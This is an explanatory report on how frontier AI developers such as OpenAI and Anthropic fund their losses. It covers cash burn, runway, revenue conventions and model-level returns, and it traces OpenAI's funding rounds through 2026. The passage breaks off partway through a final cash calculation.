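# Can frontier AI developers survive for years on investor or parent-company funding without turning a profit?

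## What keeps an AI developer that makes no profit alive?

A frontier AI developer is a company, or a unit within a company, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are separate companies, while Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. All three have two large expenses. The first is research and development, which includes staff, experiments and training (the computation that produces a model). The second is serving, or inference, which means running the finished model for users. Both require compute, the computing power of specialised chips, which developers usually rent or buy as data-centre capacity. For most of the industry's short history, sales have been far below these costs, and outside funders have covered the difference.

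A company can survive losses as long as it can pay its bills. Under Britain's *Insolvency Act 1986, Section 123*, the two main tests of whether a company is unable to pay its debts are whether a court finds that it cannot pay them as they fall due, or that its assets are worth less than its liabilities, including those that may arise only later. Profit is not part of either test, so a profitable firm whose customers pay late can still fail the first. A developer that loses billions a year can pass both if it holds enough cash from shareholders, because money paid for new shares adds to its assets without creating debt.

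The test of whether a company can pay its debts as they fall due also covers some future debts. In *Cheyne Finance*, a case the Law Society of Scotland has discussed, the court looked beyond debts due on the day but left open how far ahead to look. This matters for AI developers because they sign compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for future data-centre capacity, often whether or not they use it. A developer may have ample cash for this year's bills but owe payments in three years' time that it can't expect to meet.

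### From revenue to net loss

Press reports use the word "loss" for several different figures, which can differ by tens of billions of dollars for the same company in the same year. A hypothetical example shows how these figures are related. In one year, a developer has $10 billion in revenue, the value of everything it sold. It spends $6 billion on serving, $15 billion on research and $4 billion on everything else, from sales staff to lawyers.

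The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) compares such an account to a set of stairs, with revenue at the top and a class of cost subtracted at each step down. On the first step, the invented company subtracts the $6 billion it spent on serving, which leaves a gross profit of $4 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 40%. That is low for software, for which *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) gives 60–80% as typical. A conventional program costs very little to run for one more customer, whereas every answer from an AI model uses compute. Growth still helps a company with a positive gross margin, because each extra dollar of sales here leaves 40 cents towards research and other costs, but if the margin were negative, each new customer would add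 to the company's losses.

Subtracting research and the other costs, which total $19 billion, leaves an operating loss of $15 billion. Research alone costs more than the company's revenue, which Sevilla and colleagues estimate was also true of OpenAI in 2025.

Companies often also publish an adjusted result, which leaves out items they choose, usually pay in shares. Suppose that $3 billion of the invented company's research bill is shares given to its researchers. Leaving those out, it reports an adjusted loss of $12 billion. Companies have a fair reason to leave out pay in shares, since it can "preserve cash", as the SEC (2024) puts it in a glossary for companies raising money. But it is still a real cost to existing shareholders, because each new share reduces the portion of the company they own. Different companies may also leave out different items.

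The bottom step is the net loss, which also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of what the company owes. This last item can be much larger than everything above it. Developers have raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares later. When the company's value rises, so does the value of the shares that the noteholders will receive, and the company records the increase as a loss. If the invented company records a $20 billion loss of this kind and pays no interest or tax, its net loss is $35 billion, but the extra $20 billion uses no cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the developer's huge reported loss for early 2026 to a rising share price. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, the accounts for that half-year show a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million,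 an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion and $3.9 billion of cash coming in from operations.

### Cash burn and runway

For the question of survival, the figure to watch is cash burn: the cash that leaves in a period beyond what the business brings in. The invented company has an operating loss of $15 billion, of which $3 billion was shares and not money, so it burns $12 billion a year. Runway is the time until the cash is gone. The Business Development Bank of Canada gives the standard formula in BDC's *Cash runway*, and with yearly figures it reads:

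runway in years = cash ÷ yearly cash burn

The invented company has $30 billion in the bank and uses $12 billion a year, so its cash would last 2.5 years. The $20 billion revaluation does not change how long the cash lasts.

The formula assumes that the burn stays constant, but a fast-growing company's burn changes. The table varies one or two inputs at a time, with the gross margin held at 40% and other costs at $4 billion. Pay in shares rises and falls with research spending.

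| $ billion a year | Starting point | Revenue doubles | Revenue and research double | Research halves | Research stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Serving | 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Research | 15 | 15 | 30 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Other costs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Operating loss | 15 | 11 | 26 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Of which pay in shares | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Cash burn | 12 | 8 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
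| Runway on $30 billion | 2.5 years | 3.75 years | 1.5 years | 5 years | no limit |

Doubling revenue keeps the company going for only 15 more months. If research spending doubles too, the company is worse off than before. According to Sevilla and colleagues, sceptical investors worry that research costs may simply grow along with revenue. To break even with research spending unchanged, the company would need revenue of $47.5 billion at the same margin. Stopping research would let it break even at once, but the last column holds only while customers stay, and rivals often overtake a leading model within months.

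Burn can also exceed the operating loss. Suppose the company buys $5 billion of chips instead of renting them. Accountants spread that cost over the years the chips will be used, which is called depreciation, so this year's operating loss rises by perhaps $1 billion. But the cash goes out immediately, so burn jumps to $17 billion and runway falls to about 21 months. Prepayments reduce burn, because a customer who pays a year ahead hands over cash before the company has earned the revenue. The statement of cash flows shows both effects. According to the SEC's *Anatomy of a statement of cash flows*, it usually starts from net income, removes items that did not affect cash, and lists equipment purchases and fundraising separately.

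In practice, companies raise more money before their last month of cash. First Round Review's *Cash Runway* warns founders that too little runway weakens a company's negotiating position. Investors can see that the company has no time to look elsewhere. A developer with 2.5 years of cash might want to settle its next funding within 18 months.

### Run-rate revenue

Because so much depends on growth, developers like to quote run-rate revenue, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year. If the invented company took in $1.2 billion of its $10 billion annual revenue in December, its run rate is $14.4 billion. That fairly describes how fast it is selling at the year's end, but the company has not received $14.4 billion, and will receive that much next year only if December's customers keep buying.

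Anthropic annualises its revenue by adding 13 times the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use to 12 times a month of subscriptions, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report that Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI uses much the same method. But they count sales through cloud companies differently, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* explains. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic books the whole sale as revenue and lists Amazon's share as a marketing cost. For sales through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI has counted only its own 20% cut. A $100 purchase therefore adds $100 to revenue under Anthropic's method and $20 under OpenAI's. The choice also changes the gross margin, because marketing costs are subtracted after gross profit is calculated.

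These conventions can change a reported revenue figure by billions of dollars. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion in October 2026, about $20 billion less than earlier reports. Run rates are useful for following one company over time if it keeps calculating them the same way, but they are poor evidence of whether it can pay its bills.

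### Who covers the difference

Six kinds of funder can keep a loss-making developer going, and each expects something for the money.

Private investors, such as venture capital funds, buy shares and want to sell them later for much more than they paid. Stock market investors want the same, plus the freedom to sell on any trading day. A parent company wants models for its own products without depending on a rival for them. Suppliers of chips and cloud capacity want a large customer, and often a stake in its success. Lenders want interest and repayment on a fixed date. Governments want a national capability, for defence or the economy, that does not depend on foreigners.

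One funder can fill several of these roles. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with money and compute and, according to Sevilla and colleagues, received a large ownership stake, special rights to use the technology and a share of revenue. The data company PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest commercial partners, and points out that if either stepped back, Anthropic would lose both a major investor and a major commercial partner.

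Venture capital funds and lenders also differ in how long they can wait for their money. According to the SEC, venture capital funds typically run for ten years or more, and their money stays locked in until the company is sold or listed on a stock market. They can therefore sit through long losses, provided they still expect a good price in the end. Loans fall due on a set date, whatever anyone expects of the company. If the company then fails, lenders are paid before shareholders from whatever is left.

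An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. It gives the company access to what Fortune (2026), writing about Anthropic's plans, called "the widest possible range of investors", and it lets early backers and employees sell their shares for cash. Only part of the proceeds may extend the company's runway. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its IPO, covers both new shares and shares that existing holders are selling, and Anthropic receives no money from the existing holders' sales.

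### Rounds, valuations and down rounds

Before an IPO, a company raises money in funding rounds. In each round, a group of investors buys shares on similar terms. The price depends on the valuation, which is what the company and the investors agree the whole business is worth. Suppose the invented developer wants $24 billion, enough for two more years. If investors value it at $176 billion before their money arrives, it is worth $200 billion afterwards, and they receive 12% of it. Existing shareholders then own a smaller percentage of the company, which is called dilution.

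Valuations generally rise from one round to the next, so the smaller stake is usually worth more than the old one. Arc's *The Startup Encyclopedia* defines a down round as one at a lower valuation than the previous round. If investors now value the invented company at only $96 billion before their investment, the same $24 billion buys them 20% of it.

The company can still pay its bills for two years after a down round, but the lower valuation does slower harm. Investors commonly hold preferred stock, which can carry protection against dilution and a right to be paid first if someone buys the company. Founders and employees mostly hold common stock without those rights, so the lower valuation hurts them most. Researchers whose shares lose value may then ask for cash instead. If the invented company had to pay its $3 billion of share awards in cash, burn would rise from $12 billion to $15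 billion and the original runway would shrink from 2.5 years to two. A loss of investor confidence can therefore raise a developer's costs as well as make new funding more expensive.

### Survival and the pace of research

An AI developer survives as a company if it keeps paying its bills. Whether its research keeps its pace depends on how quickly it produces better models, and on how much compute and how many people it can put to that work compared with its rivals. A developer often manages one without the other. The invented company doubles its runway by halving its research, which would look like a success to an observer who checked only its solvency. A developer may also disappear as a company when a richer one buys it, while its researchers carry on with more compute than they had before.

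The invented company spends $6 billion on serving customers and $4 billion on activities other than research, so it could not close a $15 billion gap by cutting either. Only its research spending is large enough. A developer whose funders lose patience can therefore usually keep operating for longer, mainly by cutting research.

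## Does an AI model earn back what it cost to develop?

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both attribute their companies' losses to the cost of developing the next model. In an August 2025 interview quoted in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an imaginary developer that spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and takes in $200 million from it in 2024. It also spends $1 billion in 2024 on a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, and $10 billion in 2025 on a third. Each released model returns twice its cost, yet the company loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025. Amodei suggested treating each model as a separate company, so that the developer is collecting profits from one while founding another that costs much more.

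That example leaves out the cost of serving customers, which Amodei included when he returned to the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. In his new example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve, and brings in $4 billion of revenue. The model makes a $2 billion profit, but the developer has meanwhile spent $10 billion on the next model. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he said. He called the numbers stylised and would not give Anthropic's own.

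Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a weaker claim. "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company," he told reporters in August 2025, according to an Axios report quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (2025). He added that OpenAI could probably make a profit and stay ahead if it had to. In a December 2025 interview transcribed by Search Engine Journal, he said that income from serving models "eventually subsumes the training expense", and that OpenAI would be profitable far earlier if its training costs grew more slowly. A company that would be profitable without training has sales that cover its serving and office costs, but it may never have recovered what any of its models cost to develop.

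### Return and cost growth

Suppose a model costs K to develop and brings in a gross profit of rK the following year, when the company also spends cK on a successor. Leaving aside sales staff, offices and other overheads, the year's result is:

result = rK − cK = (r − c)K

In Amodei's podcast example, a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $3 billion, but the company spends $10 billion developing the next one, so it loses $7 billion. If the next model costs four times as much as the first, the company loses money even though the first model earned twice what it cost. The loss is twice the first model's cost. If development costs then stop growing and each model still earns twice its cost, the company makes a profit equal to the cost of one model. But if models earn less than they cost, the company loses money even when development costs don't grow.

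The annual loss alone doesn't show whether a business is good or bad. A developer with r = 2 and c = 4 loses 2K, and so does one with r = 0.5 and c = 2.5. When costs level off, the first earns K a year and the second loses 0.5K.

The table follows the better of these two companies from a first model costing $1 billion, with costs levelling off in year 4.

| $ billion | Gross profit from the previous model | Spending on the next model | Result |
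| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Year 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Year 2 | 8 | 16 | −8 |
| Year 3 | 32 | 64 | −32 |
| Year 4 | 128 | 64 | +64 |

Investors have put in $43 billion by the end of year 3, and a single year without cost growth more than repays them. But $64 billion of the $85 billion spent on development by then went into the newest model. If that model returned only half its cost, the company would get back $32 billion. Even if it trained no successor, it would be $11 billion short of repaying investors, although each of the three earlier models had returned twice its cost. Amodei allowed for such a loss in the August 2025 interview, saying that either models reach the largest practical size and the developer becomes very profitable, or they stop improving and the developer takes a one-time loss on its last investment.

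On the podcast, Amodei expected costs to level off because the size of the economy must eventually limit spending on compute. The industry's compute was growing about threefold a year, while he thought AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that a developer can charge a good margin only while its model is better than the alternatives, so it can never stop improving the model. Amodei expected AI to resemble cloud computing, where the cost of entry leaves three or four suppliers with modest but positive margins. That is plausible, but it is a claim about r as well as c, since level costs don't help a developer whose rivals undercut its prices.

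Costs are still rising steeply. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending, including both research and serving, was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A developer does not need to earn four times a model's cost to keep up with fourfold growth, because models come out more often than once a year. If it replaces its model every four months, each successor costs about 1.6 times as much as the last. Earning 1.6 times the current model's cost would then pay for the next one, though four months is a short time to earn that much.

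### GPT-5's revenue and costs

In January 2026, Sevilla and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to measure the return on one generation of OpenAI's models. They revised their estimates in March after people familiar with the matter gave them new information. OpenAI reports revenue and costs for the whole company rather than for each model, so the researchers studied the "GPT-5 bundle", which is everything OpenAI sold between the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

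They estimated revenue in those four months at about $6 billion by assuming smooth growth from just over $1 billion in July to about $1.7 billion in December. For serving costs, they started from a reported 33% margin on the year's $13.1 billion in sales, which implies that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on serving in 2025. The bundle's share of that, in proportion to its revenue, is a little over $4 billion. That leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, or a margin near 30%.

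Other running costs used up the rest, leaving OpenAI close to break-even before research. The researchers estimated these costs at about $1 billion for staff, $500 million for sales and marketing, and $200 million for offices, lawyers and administration. They left out the roughly $1.2 billion cost of OpenAI's agreement to pass about 20% of revenue to Microsoft. They reasoned that this payment divides the proceeds between two companies and is a poor guide to the economics of models in general.

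Research spending is harder to assign to one model generation. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research in 2025, by their estimate, and they counted only the part spent between the releases of its earlier model o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. Because spending was rising through the year, those four months account for about 35% of the total, or $5 billion. GPT-5 brought in 40 cents of gross profit for each dollar of research, an r of 0.4. OpenAI replaced it after four months, but at $500 million of gross profit a month, it would have needed ten months to recover the $5 billion.

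Several of these inputs are guesses. The researchers assigned 40% of staff pay to running the products because about 40% of compute went there. Their marketing figure depends on how they reconcile two press reports, one giving $300 million for all of 2024 and the other $2 billion for the first half of 2025. They think the larger number includes compute for free users, which they had already counted under serving. If they are wrong, there was a loss even before research costs. When they varied the uncertain inputs together, 90% of the outcomes for gross margin fell between 25% and 45%, and 90% of those for operating margin before research fell between −30% and 10%.

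The choice of research period matters even more. Work on earlier reasoning models went into GPT-5 but falls outside the four months, so the true cost could be higher. Some of the research inside the period will help later models, which would justify assigning less of its cost to GPT-5. As a check, the researchers extended the calculation to include GPT-5.2. By March 2026 the models together had brought in about $4 billion of gross profit against research costs of more than $7 billion. The researchers thought three more months of sales might close the gap, depending on how far the true cost exceeded $7 billion.

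Their figures imply these values of r:

| Case | Gross profit, $ billion | Research, $ billion | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central estimate | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Gross margin at the top of its range (45%) | 2.7 | 5 | 0.54 |
| After Microsoft's share of revenue | 0.8 | 5 | 0.16 |
| Without the cost of serving free users | about 4 | 5 | about 0.8 |
| With GPT-5.2, to March 2026 | about 4 | over 7 | under 0.6 |

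All of these ratios of gross profit to research spending are below 1. Using the central estimate of gross profit, the ratio would reach 1 only if $2 billion of research spending were attributed to GPT-5, less than half of what OpenAI spent on research in the four months before launch. Amodei's premise that a model returns two or three times its cost doesn't fit OpenAI in 2025. Altman's statement that OpenAI would be very profitable without training is also hard to reconcile with an operating result near zero, although the uncertainty range allows a modest profit.

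Sevilla and colleagues were not alarmed by this. Investors in fast-growing companies expect early losses, and OpenAI's revenue was tripling each year. A model that loses money can still attract customers and funding for a better one. Marketing costs usually grow more slowly than sales, so they considered gross margin a better guide to the long run than operating margin. They also saw untapped sources of income, including advertising to free users, more business customers, and several billion internet users who did not yet use ChatGPT. These are reasons to expect r to rise, but it would have to rise well above 0.4 for a model to earn back its development cost.

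### Lifetimes, prices and customers

GPT-5 had little time to earn back its development cost because rivals were close behind. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months, according to Sevilla and colleagues, who compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value very fast. Azhar (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. That figure overstates how quickly the company loses what it has built, since customers who move from one Claude model to the next still pay Anthropic. The old model's revenue falls when they switch, but part of the new model's revenue comes from customers the old model attracted.

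A developer that kept selling the same model would also have to cut its price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later. At 66% a quarter, an answer that sold for a dollar at launch would sell for about 12 cents six months later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can charge a premium for a new ability only briefly, before competition and better technology bring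 the price down.

Roodman and Bye acknowledge that test scores are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for useful work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates of the price decline, which range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, raised the possibility that some of the decline comes from developers selling below cost, with investors making up the difference.

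Cheaper computation can also raise r. If better software halves the $6 billion the invented developer spends on serving, and its prices hold, its gross margin rises from 40% to 70%. If competition forces it to pass on the whole saving, revenue falls from $10 billion to $7 billion and gross profit stays at $4 billion. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models, which anyone can download and run, threaten frontier developers less than people assume, because frontier models are getting cheaper to run as well as better. But open models limit how long a developer can charge extra for the same ability. In a review of its 2025 research, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

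A model earns money for longer if customers stay when a rival is briefly ahead. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that business customers are less fickle than consumers, and that models differ in their strengths more than cloud services do. But Anthropic's contracts give it little protection. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that its customers can leave at any time. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic told investors that most of its revenue depends on usage and that much of it comes without long-term contracts.

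Free users account for a large part of OpenAI's serving costs. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that they used 40–50% of its serving compute in 2025. Some of them later subscribe, and OpenAI expects advertising to bring in $2 per free user in 2026 and up to $15 in 2030. Dropping free users would immediately raise r to about 0.8, but OpenAI would lose most of its audience. A developer can also lose money on customers who pay a flat price. In January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it more than expected (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions*).

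### Estimates from 2026

Margins improved sharply after GPT-5. In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said OpenAI had served GPT-4 at a loss. He estimated that compute, measured by the power it draws, costs $10–15 million per megawatt a year, and that Anthropic takes in up to $50 million for each megawatt that serves customers. Those figures imply a gross margin of 70–80% at best. He also estimated that 40% of compute serves customers. At that share, a developer could take in $20 million for every megawatt it rents, including those used for research, which is more than the $10–15 million each megawatt costs.

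*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's accounts that revenue per dollar of compute, including training, rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the quarter to June 2026, when Anthropic made an operating profit. In that quarter, sales of existing models paid for the development of their successors, so r was above c. This is much stronger evidence for Amodei's argument than his own examples.

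One good quarter may not last, though. Amodei has explained that a developer must order data-centre capacity a year or two before it knows what customers will want. He told the podcast that a developer makes a profit when it underestimates demand, because customers then take compute meant for research, and a loss when it overestimates it. A sudden rise in sales can therefore lift r above c until the next capacity arrives. Suppliers may also take more of the gain. According to Dylan Patel, SpaceX has charged Anthropic and Google $25–40 million per megawatt. At $40 million, Anthropic would have a gross margin of only 20%, even with its best revenue.

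### If a developer stopped research

The GPT-5 estimates suggest that OpenAI could have removed most of its operating loss in late 2025 by stopping research. It would still have had to pay Microsoft's share of revenue and, if the less favourable estimates are right, part of its running costs. The saving would last only while customers stayed. Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that a developer that trained no successor would "make profit for two months" and then lose its margins. GPT-5 held its lead for about three months, and open models on ordinary hardware would catch up within about a year. Business customers may take longer than that to change supplier, but a developer that had stopped research would have nothing better to offer them when they next compared prices. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can automate its own research.

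A developer that stopped research would still have to pay for the compute it had committed to buy. Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion of it due before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht. If the invented developer stopped research and lost half its customers, its revenue would fall to $5 billion while its other costs stayed at $4 billion. If it could cancel the compute those customers used, its serving costs would fall to $3 billion and it would lose $2 billion a year. If it had to keep paying the full $6 billion for serving, it would lose $5 billion. If it also had to keep paying $8 billion for compute it had rented for research, it would lose $13 billion, more than the $12 billion a year it burned while doing the research.

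A developer might be able to rent out its unused computing capacity, if its contracts allow that. In 2026 compute was scarce enough for SpaceX to sell it well above the usual price. But if the developer were in trouble because demand for AI had fallen everywhere, its rivals would have spare capacity too.

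## How has OpenAI paid for its losses, and how long can it go on?

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its founders and backers, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, pledged $1 billion but gave far less. According to an account OpenAI published in 2024, Musk donated less than $45 million and other donors gave a total of more than $90 million. The donors had no obligation to pay the rest and earned no return on what they gave.

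In 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the non-profit's control that let investors make a capped profit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, added more in 2021 and made a much larger commitment in January 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT. It promised $13 billion in all and had paid $11.6 billion by September 2025. In return OpenAI agreed to run its models on Microsoft's cloud, so much of the money went back to Microsoft. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes the original deal as a trade of compute for a share of profits.

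### The 2025 round and the conversion

New investors disliked the cap and wanted ordinary shares. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. The Japanese investment group SoftBank set a tighter deadline. Its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes an investment of up to $40 billion, of which SoftBank planned to pass $10 billion to co-investors. The first $10 billion came in April 2025, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise by the end of the year.

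OpenAI finished the reorganisation in October 2025. It removed the cap on returns and became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The non-profit kept control and about a quarter of the shares. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

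Five days later, OpenAI closed its books with just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it in cash. SoftBank's last payment was nearly as large as that cash balance. Unless the other assets included securities it could sell, OpenAI had nearly used up all the money it had raised before that payment.

### The audited accounts

Those year-end figures come from *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Ed Zitron, a commentator known for his scepticism about AI, obtained OpenAI's audited accounts, and the Financial Times verified the documents. OpenAI's 2025 revenue beat the company's own target, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

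| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue, mostly serving | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Result before research | −0.97 | −1.73 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

Even without its research spending, OpenAI would have lost $1.7 billion in 2025. That is further evidence against Altman's claim that OpenAI would be profitable without training costs, unless he was also leaving out other costs such as pay in shares. The accounts show a better gross margin than Sevilla and colleagues had estimated from press reports (43% instead of 33%), but also higher research costs ($19 billion instead of $15 billion) and far higher marketing costs. Their guess that marketing included compute for free users now looks doubtful, because only $527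 million of the $5.73 billion that OpenAI booked as sales and marketing went to Microsoft, its main supplier of compute. Most of the rest was probably ordinary marketing and pay, though other cloud companies may have supplied some compute.

OpenAI's revenue grew three and a half times in a year, while its operating loss grew about 2.4 times. Research cost $2.11 for each dollar of revenue in 2024 and $1.47 in 2025. The loss shrank relative to revenue, but the company needed $12 billion more from outsiders or non-cash pay to cover the year's costs.

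The "nearly 8X" in Zitron's headline refers to the net loss, for which the accounts give two figures in 2025: $60.35 billion and $38.53 billion. The larger figure is the operating loss plus $41.55 billion for a rise in the value of convertible interests and warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), minus about $2 billion for interest income and other small items. The $41.55 billion revaluation used no cash, like the one behind Anthropic's net loss.

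The smaller figure is one group of owners' share of the same loss. When an organisation controls a business that outsiders partly own, its accounts include the whole loss and then assign part of it to the outsiders. OpenAI assigned them $17.87 billion under one heading and $3.95 billion under another, which leaves $38.53 billion. Zitron describes this as removing costs, and he found the same step in the 2024 accounts unclear. But the step only divides the loss among OpenAI's owners and doesn't reduce its spending.

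OpenAI's cash burn was much lower than any of these losses. According to The Economist's *The future of OpenAI in 2026*, leaked figures put it at about $9 billion for 2025, less than half the operating loss. Part of the difference is pay in shares, and part is unpaid bills. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year. Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion for 2025, which was half of OpenAI's costs and more than Microsoft had promised to invest since 2019.

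### $122 billion in 2026

According to The Economist, OpenAI had raised more than $60 billion by the end of 2025, more than any private company before it. Its next round raised about twice that amount. *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced the first $110 billion on 27 February, with $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, and valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the investment. Other investors brought the round to $122 billion in March, which valued the company at $852 billion including the new money.

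OpenAI had received very little of this money when it announced the funding. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes Amazon's first-quarter filing, which shows that Amazon had paid $15 billion. Amazon had to pay the other $35 billion only once OpenAI reached certain milestones or listed its shares in the United States, though it could pay sooner. The Financial Times reported that the milestone was artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. People disagree about what would count, so Amazon might have waited years to pay the rest.

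Amazon paid the rest of its investment before OpenAI listed. According to TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese news item on Amazon's second-quarter filing, it paid $13.7 billion between April and June and the remaining $21.3 billion by the end of July. Either OpenAI had met the milestones or Amazon had decided to pay early. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* puts the resulting stake at roughly 5%. Because Amazon has already paid, the later delay to OpenAI's IPO does not hold up any of this money.

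SoftBank agreed to invest in OpenAI in three payments of $10 billion each (SoftBank, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). It made the first on 1 April (SoftBank, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026) and the second on 1 July (SoftBank, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026). It borrowed the full amount both times through a bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower plans to replace with longer-term financing. It planned to make the third payment on 1 October.

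It is harder to tell how much Nvidia has paid. In February it committed $30 billion, much less than the up to $100 billion, in steps of $10 billion, that it had talked of investing in 2025. Nvidia (2026) reports net additions of $31.0 billion to its holdings in all private companies in the six months to 26 July. It could have paid OpenAI the full $30 billion by then only if it had added very little, on balance, to its other holdings. It had also committed to invest another $25 billion in AI developers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, including $18 billion in the six months to January 2027. Some of that $25 billion may be for OpenAI.

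### Higher burn and a smaller round

OpenAI's spending rose faster than its forecast revenue could cover. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November. Including stock-based pay, the loss was about $13.5 billion, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The larger loss implies costs of about $23.5 billion in three months, compared with $34 billion in all of 2025.

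The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported at the start of December that the company would burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure was roughly 80% above an earlier forecast, which must have been about $25 billion. A year before, the leaked figures in The Economist had put 2026 burn at $17 billion. An even older projection, cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI could reportedly run out of cash by mid-2027*, had burn reaching $40 billion in 2028, so OpenAI passed that level two years early.

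In July OpenAI gave investors a longer forecast, which showed it burning a total of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Dina. That number is probably too low, because the company has a record of underestimating its burn. It could still turn out too high if revenue grows faster than OpenAI expects or if the company cuts its plans.

Investors became harder to persuade. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* that OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but cut those targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion. Investors wired $11 billion on 6 November, and up to $9 billion more could follow, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. In early December OpenAI was still trying to close the round and had given investors extra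 time. Some backers were irritated that it had presented the lower valuation as a benefit to them, and some advisers said they had never seen so little interest among wealthy private clients.

The round valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, well above the $852 billion of March. The amount raised is a greater worry, because at the cash burn expected for 2027, $20 billion would last six months and the $11 billion already paid would last a little over three. OpenAI has also delayed its IPO from 2026 to the first half of 2027, and its lack of a credit rating makes borrowing expensive.

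### How long the cash lasts

OpenAI does not publish a running cash balance, but its backers' filings make an estimate possible. It started 2026 with about $25 billion. Adding the $11 billion from November and subtracting $45 billion of burn gives:

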